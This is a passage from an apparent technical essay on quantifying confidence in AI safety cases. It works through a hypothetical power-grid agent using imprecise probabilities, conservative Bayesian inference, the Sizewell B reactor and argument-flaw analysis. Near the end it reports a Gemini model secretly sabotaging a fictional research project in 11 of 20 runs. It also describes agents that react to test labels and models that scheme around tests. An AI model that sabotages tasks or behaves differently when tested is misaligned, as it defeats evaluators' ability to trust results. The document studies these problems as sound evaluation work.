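Most users set s to 1 or 2. With s = 1 and two possible outcomes, the model's range for a claim such as "h is at most 0.01" includes the results of the usual significance tests and of the common single priors. Bernard also gives arguments for s = 2 when there are many possible outcomes, but he considers the choice of s unsettled because no one has found a principle that sets an upper limit on it.

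A test on reactor-style reliability data suggests that s = 2 can be too low. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) considers a system with four redundant components and estimates the probability that, if something fails, all four fail together. The analyst starts with an estimate of 0.005 and then sees 36 failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. With s = 2, the estimate drops to about 0.0003. That is a large drop for weak evidence, because a true probability of 0.005 would still give an 83% chance of seeing no fourfold failure in 36.

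Troffaes and colleagues therefore also use a range for s, from 1 to 10, which gives a probability between 0.00014 and 0.0011. To find the upper end of the range for s, they ask the analyst how many single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. The utility could ask its engineers the same question about clean feed losses. If they answered "ten", the probability range after ten clean losses would be 0 to 0.5.

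The starting range can be narrower than 0 to 1 if there is other evidence. Troffaes and colleagues give an example with invented but typical figures for north-east England, where two power lines supply a group of customers. National statistics suggest that between 10% and 20% of line failures affect both lines, but on this network 3 of 11 did. With s, the weight given to the starting range, between 1 and 4, their method gives a range of about 23% to 27%. Letting s vary gives a wider range than fixing it at 4, because the local record conflicts with the national figures.

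### Ranges that never narrow

A vacuous range can remain vacuous whatever the evidence, a problem known as belief inertia. The colleague in the first section thought the agent either always stops or has a fault that makes the chance of harm 0.2. Suppose the colleague had no idea how likely the fault was and gave it a range from 0 to 1. Ten clean feed losses are about nine times as likely without the fault as with it, so they should reduce the probability of a fault. But a starting probability of 1 stays at 1, and one close enough to 1 stays close to it, so the range is still 0 to 1 after any number of clean losses.

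If the colleague instead starts with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, ten clean losses move it to between 0.01 and 0.49, and fifty lower its upper end to about 0.0001. The difficulty therefore comes from the extreme distributions. Walley accepted this difficulty because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state from which no one should expect useful conclusions. He recommended nearly vacuous ranges instead. Susanna Rinard also argues that a vacuous starting range is never a legitimate state of belief. Another suggestion is to drop distributions that made the observed evidence extremely improbable, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the details still need to be worked out.

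Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is quite general if the set has to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise opinions avoids it.

The range in Walley's beta model starts at 0 to 1 but narrows after a single instance. This is possible because the model is vacuous about the next outcome but not about every question concerning h. Each of its starting distributions treats h as uncertain and gives the starting opinion the same limited strength. However, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that this ability to learn disappears if observations can be wrong.

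Suppose the utility's log records one in a million harmful feed losses as safe. After 299 clean entries, the upper probability of harm is still 1, because some of the starting distributions put so much weight on harm that 299 recording errors in a row remain the most probable explanation. If recording were perfect, a single clean entry would rule that explanation out. With only one starting distribution, such as the uniform one, an error rate this small would make almost no difference.

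Because few logs are perfect, Piatti and colleagues conclude that assessors should start from weak opinions, though stronger than Walley's. If the utility excludes starting means above 0.9, the 299 entries lower the upper probability to about 0.006. The utility then has to justify the exclusion with something other than the log, such as an engineering analysis of the handover routine.

### Bounding h when q is uncertain

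Ranges can also be combined by the ratio formula. If the assessor has an upper bound on P(H and S) and a lower bound on q, then

h ≤ (highest P(H and S)) / (lowest q)

Suppose cable records show that storms cut the feed in at least 1 in a million runs, and a separate analysis of the relays that block dangerous switching shows that a feed loss and harm occur together in at most 1 in 100 million runs. Then h is at most 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁶, or 0.01, and the claim holds even though neither probability is known exactly.

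This calculation needs a lower limit on how often the hazard occurs, whereas safety engineers usually look for an upper one. If the records support a lower limit of only one feed loss in ten million runs, the upper bound on h rises to 0.1. At one in 100 million, the bound reaches 1 and gives no information.

Now suppose the scenario is the loss of both links, and the planners are not sure that it can happen at all. They put q between 0 and 10⁻⁵, with the same limit of 10⁻⁸ on P(H and S). The lower probability of S is zero, and there are two standard ways to condition on it, which *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) sets side by side:

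- Natural extension applies the ratio formula to every distribution if the lower probability of S is positive. If it is zero, natural extension returns a vacuous range.
- Regular extension discards the distributions that give S probability zero and applies the ratio formula to the rest. If none are left, it also returns a vacuous range.

The two methods differ only when some distributions give S probability zero and others do not. Natural extension is more cautious, and any coherent answer lies between the answers they give.

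For the planners, both methods give a range of 0 to 1 for h. Regular extension discards the distributions in which q is zero, but the set still includes one in which q is 10⁻⁸ and the agent causes harm every time, so h is 1. That distribution satisfies both limits. Because the limits don't constrain h, someone has to judge it directly.

Suppose the engineers study the handover routine and conclude that, if both links fail, the probability of harm is between 0.002 and 0.01. The planners add this judgement to the credal set, so every distribution with a positive q now has an h in that range. Regular extension returns 0.002 to 0.01. Natural extension still returns 0 to 1, so the engineers' judgement has no effect on its result, merely because the set allows q to be zero.

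Several authors find natural extension too cautious in such cases. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* points out that Walley's own Dirichlet model needs regular extension. Some of the model's starting distributions put the probability of harm arbitrarily close to 1, so the lower probability of a clean feed loss is zero. Natural extension would therefore leave the range at 0 to 1 after any number of clean losses. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) gives the example of two quantities with a joint bell-shaped distribution. Each exact value of the first has probability zero, but the second still has an ordinary bell-shaped distribution given any such value.

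If every distribution gives S probability zero, regular extension has no distribution to update. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) covers this case for networks of connected variables and favors keeping the range the analyst assigned separately for that condition. Popper functions do the same with single probabilities. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) replaces the credal set with a list of the bets the analyst would accept. The list can include bets that are called off unless S occurs, so it can represent an opinion about h whatever the probability of S.

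### Choosing with a range

Suppose the utility has to choose between two agents. The new one has been through ten feed losses without causing harm, so Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 0.167 for the probability of harm. The old one has been through 148 losses and caused harm in four, so its range is 0.027 to 0.04.

The gamma-maximin rule ranks each option by its worst expected result over the credal set. It favours the old agent, whose worst-case probability of harm is 0.04, compared with 0.167 for the new agent. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Levi's rule allows either agent, because the new one is better if its probability of harm is near 0 and worse if it is near 0.167.

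Neither agent meets a limit of 0.01. The old agent's whole range is above the limit, so more testing is unlikely to help it. The new agent's range includes the limit, so the utility could reasonably pay for more tests before deciding. Single estimates from the uniform prior, 0.083 for the new agent and 0.033 for the old, would hide this difference and make the new agent look worse.

Worst-case reasoning also explains why many people would rather bet on red than on blue in Ellsberg's urn, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability distribution fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that it is less likely. Both preferences make sense if people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on blue could have no chance of winning.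 A bet against red wins with probability 2/3, while a bet against blue could have only a 1/3 chance.

Assessors of safety-critical software already use a version of this rule. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe assessors accepting or rejecting software based on the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that fits their beliefs. They stress that no distribution is cautious for every claim, so the assessor has to recalculate the worst case when the claim changes.

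### Evidence that widens a range

New evidence can widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose one of the utility's 100 control centres, chosen at random, still runs an old version of the agent that causes harm in every feed loss, and the other 99 run a new version that never does. The probability of harm in a feed loss is then exactly 0.01 for any one centre.

Each centre has a status lamp that shows one colour for the old version and another for the new, but no one at this centre remembers which is which. The operator puts the probability that green means "old" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Whether the lamp is green or red, the probability that this centre has the old version then ranges from about 0.001 to 0.083. Before looking at the lamp, the operator had a single precise figure for that probability.

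The philosopher Roger White, who used a similar example with a painted coin, considers this a serious defect. The lamp seems irrelevant to someone who doesn't know the code. And under a principle called reflection, people's present opinions must match what they expect to think later, so an operator who knows in advance that the range will be 0.001 to 0.083 after looking should adopt that range now.

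Defenders reply that the lamp is irrelevant only if the two codes are equally likely. If green probably means "old", a green lamp should raise the operator's figure and a red one should lower it. Each distribution in the set also obeys reflection. For example, with a 0.9 probability that green means "old", the figure rises to 0.083 after green and falls to 0.001 after red, and the average, weighted by how likely each colour is, is 0.01. The range after green is the same as the range after red, but the sets of distributions that produce them differ, because the distributions that give a high figure after green give a low one after red.

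Dilation still causes problems for worst-case decisions. If the utility switches off any agent whose upper probability of harm exceeds 0.02, it will run this one until someone looks at the lamp, then switch it off whatever colour the lamp is. If switching off is expensive, the utility would do better by its own rule to pay someone to cover the lamp. By contrast, free information never makes the expected result worse for a person with a single probability.

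The wide range is useful as a warning that the meaning of the lamp now matters. The operator can phone two other centres and ask what colour their lamps are. Since 99 of the 100 lamps show the same colour, the answers would nearly settle the question.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. He grants that ranges look attractive. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste. But he thinks no one can explain how a range should guide choices.

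His argument uses two bets on whether it will rain, offered one after the other to someone who knows both are coming and whose opinion about rain won't change in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Suppose someone is offered two bets on rain. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and bet B has the opposite payoffs. A person with a precise probability of rain will accept A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so they will always accept at least one. Someone with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 has no clear reason to accept either bet. Levi's rule allows them to refuse both, although taking both would guarantee $5. Elga considers refusing both plainly irrational.

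Elga also rejects three obvious repairs. The first is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but a person who accepts exact prices has no reason to avoid an exact probability. The second is to say that refusing A narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes B attractive, but turning down a bet is no evidence about rain. The third is to say that refusing A commits the person to accepting B. But B's payoffs are the same whether or not A was offered first, so Elga sees no reason for a person who cares only about money to treat B differently.

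Elga later accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the argument fails against one cautious rule, the worst-case rule. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. On its own, A has a worst expected result of −$5, at a 0.8 probability of rain, and B has one of −$7.50, at 0.1. But once the person has accepted A, adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. They can foresee that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing, so they accept A. Elga notes that the rule has a drawback, which is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid information, as in the case of the lamp.

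Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people who use ranges can still choose reasonably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a problem with decision rules would not show that ranges misdescribe belief. Similarly, someone with no settled preference between two careers can make a poor sequence of choices.

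Even if Elga is right, a safety case can need ranges. His argument concerns the opinions of one perfectly rational person, and it allows two such people to have different precise probabilities on the same evidence. A developer who puts h at 0.002 and a regulator who puts it at 0.03 could both be rational by his standard. A document that both have to sign can record the range between their figures. The regulator can check whether the upper end of that range is below the limit.

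## Doubt about the argument behind the claim

A range with an upper end below the limit is reassuring only if the reasoning behind it is right. The utility's engineers may have misread the cable records, tested an old version of the agent or overlooked a way for the handover to fail. A bound on h therefore needs a stated confidence, which is one minus the doubt about the argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses weather forecasts to explain how the two numbers differ. A forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty can predict sun with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the forecaster's methods, not the weather. Similarly, in "h is at most 0.001, with 99% confidence", the 0.001 is a limit on the agent's h, while the 99% is the confidence in the argument for that limit.

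The same evidence supports a strict bound with less confidence than a loose one. Starting from a flat distribution, the ten clean feed losses support a bound of 0.24 with 95% confidence, but a bound of 0.1 with only 69% confidence.

### The Sizewell B reactor

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide how far to trust the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the design had a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers to protect against the more likely ones. In October 1991, a minister said that the nuclear inspectors would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

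*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a case in which a reactor's software was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, relying on the quality of its development and on extensive analysis of its code. Large-scale realistic testing supported the figure of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence only after they had licensed the reactor.

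At one stage, the reasoning seems to have been that people were fairly confident in 1 in 10,000, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. But no one had said how confident the assessors were, how confident they needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. A later government study group discussed a principle that safety cases should make people "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. No one had adopted the proposed principle by 2011.

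### The worst case behind a stated confidence

Bishop and colleagues worked out when the Sizewell reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has doubt x that h is at most y, and will say nothing more. The assessor's probability of harm in the next occurrence of the scenario is the average of h over everything the assessor thinks possible. This average is highest if h is exactly y whenever the bound is true, and 1 whenever it is false:

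P(H given S) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the utility is 99% confident that h is at most 0.001, then x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, and the worst case is about 0.011. The utility therefore cannot quite support its limit of 0.01, even though its bound is ten times stricter. Nearly all of the 0.011 comes from the 1% doubt. A bound of 1 in a million with the same confidence would only reduce the worst case to about 0.01, because the worst case can never be lower than x.

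An assessor who uses a bound of 1 in 10,000 to justify treating 0.001 as the probability of failure, as at Sizewell, would need to be at least 99.91% confident in the bound, which leaves a doubt of at most 0.0009. Bishop and colleagues consider the formula too pessimistic to be useful on its own.

The utility can improve the result by limiting how bad things could be if the main argument fails. Suppose relays that work independently of the agent are certain to keep h below 0.1. The worst case then falls to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002. This loose bound on h helps far more than any tightening of y, because it limits the harm in the cases where the utility is wrong about the agent.

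The figure of 0.011 also applies only to a single feed loss. Treating it as a constant chance over 100 losses would give a 67% probability of at least one harmful loss. The worst case consistent with the utility's beliefs is only about 10%, because the bound depends on a lasting fact about the agent and is therefore either true for all 100 losses or false for all of them. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating the single-loss figure as a constant chance and advise calculating a separate worst case for a run of demands.

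### Conservative Bayesian inference

The picture improves once the system has a clean record. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind the City A and City B example, combines such a record with an assessor's incomplete beliefs in four steps:

1. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 95% confidence that h is at most 0.0005.
2. The analyst considers every starting distribution that fits those beliefs, which together form a credal set.
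3. The analyst updates each distribution on the test results.
4. The analyst reports the least favourable answer.

Before any tests, the worst distribution puts all the doubt at h = 1. One clean feed loss rules this out, because an agent with h = 1 would have caused harm. The worst distribution then puts the doubt at a lower value of h, high enough to be dangerous but low enough for the agent to have had a fair chance of passing. After ten clean losses, this value is about 0.09. An agent with that h would still get through ten losses without harm 38% of the time.

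Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand for a bound of 0.0005. For the grid agent, each demand is a feed loss.

| Clean instances | 90% initial confidence | 95% initial confidence | 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
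| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

After ten clean losses, engineers who began with 90% confidence could put the probability of harm in the next loss at no more than 0.0042, compared with 0.083 from a uniform prior. Most of the improvement comes from the initial 90%, so the utility has to justify that figure with other evidence, such as an analysis of the handover routine. If the engineers were 90% confident partly because of the ten clean losses, they would be counting those losses twice.

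No record, however long, brings the result below 0.0005, because the assessor has given no reason to think h is any lower. The assessor can get a lower result by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. If the assessor gives half of the initial probability to a fault-free system and has 99% confidence in the bound, the worst case after 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.00019 instead of 0.00050. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether the designers of a simple program got it completely right than to put a probability on a tiny failure rate.

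Such a belief might be reasonable for a short, conventional handover program, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that engineers cannot yet prove that the design of a machine-learning system is correct. They suggest basing the initial confidence on simpler safety systems that can stop the vehicle.

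They also show that a conservative method does not always require more testing. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A company that is already 90% confident that its vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million. That difference of about 400 million miles comes from a judgement made before the road tests, so a regulator should examine that judgement at least as closely as the mileage.

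### Cautious about one claim at a time

Early versions of the method covered special cases, usually with one stated bound and no failures. Salako and Muhammad solved a more general problem, in which the assessor can give probabilities for any number of ranges and the tests can include failures. They calculate the lowest probability that the next m demands will all pass without failure. The worst distribution always puts the whole probability of each range at a single point. It represents the most pessimistic opinion the assessor has not ruled out, rather than what the assessor thinks.

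Salako and Muhammad's results show how much an ordinary starting distribution can add to the evidence. With a uniform distribution, software needs 4,602 clean demands to reach a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be clean. When they kept only the probabilities that this distribution gives to three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the requirement rose to 46,861. An assessor who uses the full uniform distribution therefore needs about 42,000 fewer tests because of details in its shape that they may have no evidence for.

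Failures can have an even larger effect. Suppose the assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges of the software's chance of failure, "at most y" and "above y", and the software then fails once. The worst distribution places all of the lower range's probability on a zero chance of failure, meaning that the software is perfect. The failure rules this out, so only the upper range remains, and the software might fail nearly every time. No number of later successes can then raise the worst-case probability of future clean operation above zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to say in advance that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

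Salako and Muhammad warn that a distribution is conservative only for a particular claim, and this also applies to the grid agent. Suppose the utility is 99% confident that h is at most 0.001 and then sees ten feed losses without harm. The probability of harm in the next loss is highest, at about 0.00135, if the analyst places the remaining 1% of probability near h = 0.09. The confidence that h is at most 0.001 is lowest if the analyst places that 1% just above 0.001 instead. An agent with h just above 0.001 would be almost as likely to pass ten times as one that meets the bound, so the confidence stays at 99%. Using this second distribution to predict harm in the next loss would give 0.001, about a quarter below the worst case.

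### When clean tests lower confidence

All these results assume that test outcomes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* examines what happens when the assessor is not sure of this. It uses a model with two unknowns, the probability of failure on a demand and the probability that one failure is followed by another. In an example with a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000, three assessors with different starting opinions each allow a 5% chance of positive correlation between successive results and a 5% chance of negative correlation.

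As clean tests accumulate, the assessors' worst-case confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation has no noticeable effect, so the fall is due entirely to the possibility of positive correlation.

In the extreme case, where every test repeats the result of the first, software with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests. Software that meets the target with a failure probability of 0.00005, and whose tests are independent, has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. A long enough run of passed tests is therefore more likely with bad software and repetitive tests than with good software and independent tests.

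The tests might all be easy in the same way, or the program that checks the results might miss failures. If the utility simulated 100,000 feed losses by replaying one mild storm, more replays would not help. It would do better to vary the storms and to plant known failures to see whether the checker finds them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Conservative Bayesian inference can include doubts that the assessor has put into the model, but the model itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk estimate is always conditional on the argument that produced it. The probability of harm is therefore

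P(H) = P(H given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(H given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose that, according to an argument, the probability of a disaster is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that if it does, the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of disaster is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of an error. The bound x + y − xy has the same structure, but assumes that harm is certain if the assessor is wrong.

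A 1% error rate is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. These comparisons are rough, since a safety case may be checked more carefully than a typical paper but also has more steps that could go wrong.

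To make P(flawed) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. The prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test failed because of the model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out one reaction, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of the theory, since no one yet knew about radioactivity. An independent team that repeats the calculations would find an arithmetic mistake but could easily share a mistaken theory.

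### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and stars have survived them. One analysis concluded from this that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

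The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. Two researchers did find a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The researchers repaired the argument and obtained an even lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

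Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the larger collider at CERN would have to be to be tolerable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying the Earth, with its 6.5 billion people, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a probability that low without a further argument.

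They nevertheless praised the structure of CERN's case about black holes, which had three layers that would all have to fail for the danger to be real. Established physics implies that such black holes would decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they could also lose their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

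According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at CERN, but one of them mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. This figure is of little use because the argument behind it could be flawed. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each only 1 in a billion, the formula would still give a total of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

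### Where the missing number comes from

The main difficulty is that there is no evident way to estimate P(H given a flawed argument). Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the collider. In the worked case, changing this value from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the total probability of H from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. The result therefore depends mostly on a guess about what happens if the argument fails.

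*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar objection about risks from AI by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert opinion, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to use a rough number, but it does not make the number more accurate. The formula is better at showing that a single argument cannot establish a risk of 1 in a billion than at showing what the risk is.

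Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. A flaw in an argument could mean the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of 1 in a billion leaves far more room for error above it than below it. No argument can remove all doubt, but a second, independent argument reduces it. The formula doesn't rule out harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Their own argument may be wrong, but even a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million would justify a figure of about 1 in 10 million.

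The missing number, h, can be easier to find for a conditional claim. If the utility's argument depends on the handover routine, engineers can switch the routine off in a simulator and measure how often the agent then causes harm. This gives h for one important way the argument could fail.

Conditional claims also have a complication of their own, which is that the scenario may be evidence against the argument. Every probability in the formula then has to be conditional on S:

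P(H given S) = P(H given S and sound) × P(sound given S) + P(H given S and flawed) × P(flawed given S)

Suppose the utility's argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and h is 0.001 if it is sound and 0.2 if it is not. Using the 1% directly gives a probability of harm of about 0.003. But suppose the most likely flaw is a weakness in the cables that also affects the handover and raises the rate of feed losses from 1 in a million runs to 1 in 10,000. Once a feed loss occurs, the argument is about as likely to be flawed as sound, and the probability of harm is about 0.1. For the planners who assumed that the two links would never fail together, the first double failure would prove their model wrong. A safety case should therefore include an assessment of how much of its argument would still be credible if the scenario occurred.

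### Finding the flaws

A reviewer can look for specific flaws in an argument instead of assigning one probability to every possible flaw. Barrett and colleagues test this approach on a sample argument that an AI system is not capable of serious cyberattacks. They follow Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method uses the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that the evidence does not support the claim. For the grid agent, examples would be, respectively, a record of a harmful feed loss, a fault in the simulator, and the discovery that sound tests were run on the wrong software version.

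In the cyberattack argument, the developer claims it would take a dangerous system offline within a day and cites a successful drill as evidence. The defeater is that executives might ignore the procedure when a shutdown would cost them money. Until the developer resolves such a doubt, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim and everything that depends on it as unsupported. The developer can resolve it by showing that the doubt is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, or explicitly accepting the remaining risk if it is minor.

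People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend asking others to attack it. The team first imagines that the case has failed and asks why. Colleagues from outside the team, and then external reviewers, look for further defeaters. An outside review of a missile defence system once found a risk of accidental launch. If there are too many defeaters to investigate at once, the team should start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then rank the rest by how likely they are to be right, how much they affect overall confidence and how much work they need.

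### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence remains. Their example claim, that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, depends on seven separate judgements. Multiplying illustrative confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for these judgements gives 17% for the claim. This assumes that the judgements are independent. Adding up the doubts avoids that assumption, but the total exceeds 100%, so confidence in the claim could be as low as zero. To reach 95% overall, each judgement would need about 99.3%, and the claim is only a small part of the full safety case.

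Even 95% would be too low for many conditional claims. Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, a developer with 5% doubt about the argument cannot support a probability of harm below 0.05 without also knowing something about what happens if the argument is wrong. Another weakness of the calculation is that a more detailed safety case scores lower, because every added claim brings some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using such figures mainly to compare arguments or to find their weakest parts. Of 19 practitioners interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

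To make individual judgements more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel estimated a 67% probability that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns and a 19% probability that models scheme to get around the tests. Repeated runs typically differed by only a few percentage points, so the method is consistent, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. A trial on 100 forecasting questions with known answers provides better evidence. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a public forecasting site, although few of the questions resembled a judgement about a safety case.

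Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the executives who decide whether to deploy a system a simple chart showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. An evaluator can add a signed statement of which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove the claim wrong. Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance of a bad outcome instead of the chance of a good one, because people take more risks when they hear the positive version. For the grid agent, the utility would report a 1% chance that the bound on h is false rather than 99% confidence that it is true.

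## Staging the scenario in tests and simulations

The utility would need more than 800 years to collect 299 natural feed losses, but its testers could disconnect the feed 299 times in a few weeks. If the agent never causes harm in these staged tests, the utility can say with 95% confidence that the probability of harm in a staged loss is at most 0.01. To say the same about real losses, it needs three premises:

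1. The staged scenario shares every feature of the real one that affects the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent does not respond to the staging itself.
3. The staged cases represent the real ones, so each kind of case is as common in the tests as in use.

### How the premises fail

Suppose the simulated operators always answer the agent within ten seconds, while real operators in a storm take twenty minutes. An agent that hands over to the operators and waits will pass every test, regardless of what it would do if they took twenty minutes to answer. More tests would make the estimate for quick answers more precise but give no information about slow ones.

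If the simulator's data carry a label and the agent has learned to stop whenever it sees the label, the tests measure its reaction to the label and can understate h. The tests would overstate h if the agent took the outage for a drill and kept scheduling work because it assumed that no crews would go out.

An unrepresentative mix is easier to correct. A tester who knows how common each kind of feed loss is in use can reweight the results to correct the difference between conditioning and intervening, as in the storm example. Reweighting cannot account for kinds of loss that the tests left out.

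Some evaluators deliberately choose an unrepresentative mix of scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated situations in which AI agents misbehave. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project in 11 of 20 runs. Because the search targeted failures and the scenarios often included details tailored to particular models, the 55% rate does not estimate how often the model would sabotage real projects. The test also does not rule out sabotage by the ten models that never did it in 20 runs each. Zero cases in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of 14% even in this scenario, and Lynch and colleagues note that a different version of it might have drawn out similar failures in other models.

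### An allowance for the gap

If the premises hold only approximately, the utility can add an allowance. Let t be the probability of harm in the staged scenario, and let δ be the most by which the real risk could exceed it. Then

h ≤ t + δ

If the engineers can defend a δ of 0.005, the utility has to show that t is at most 0.005 to support the claim that h is at most 0.01. That takes 598 clean staged losses instead of 299. If δ is 0.01 or more, no number of staged tests is enough. Doubts can also add up, so an assessor with 5% doubt about the bound on t and 5% doubt about δ could have as much as 10% doubt about the bound on h.

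There is a general way to limit δ. Imagine an observer who reads the complete record of a feed loss and guesses whether it was real or staged, when both are equally likely. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible observer. If the record also shows whether harm occurred, then

δ ≤ 2a − 1

An observer can use harm itself as a clue, guessing "real" after a harmful loss and "staged" after a safe one. This guess is right with probability 1/2 + (h − t)/2, where h and t are the probabilities that real and staged losses end in harm. If real losses ended in harm 10 percentage points more often than staged ones, the guess would be right 55% of the time, and the best observer would do at least as well.

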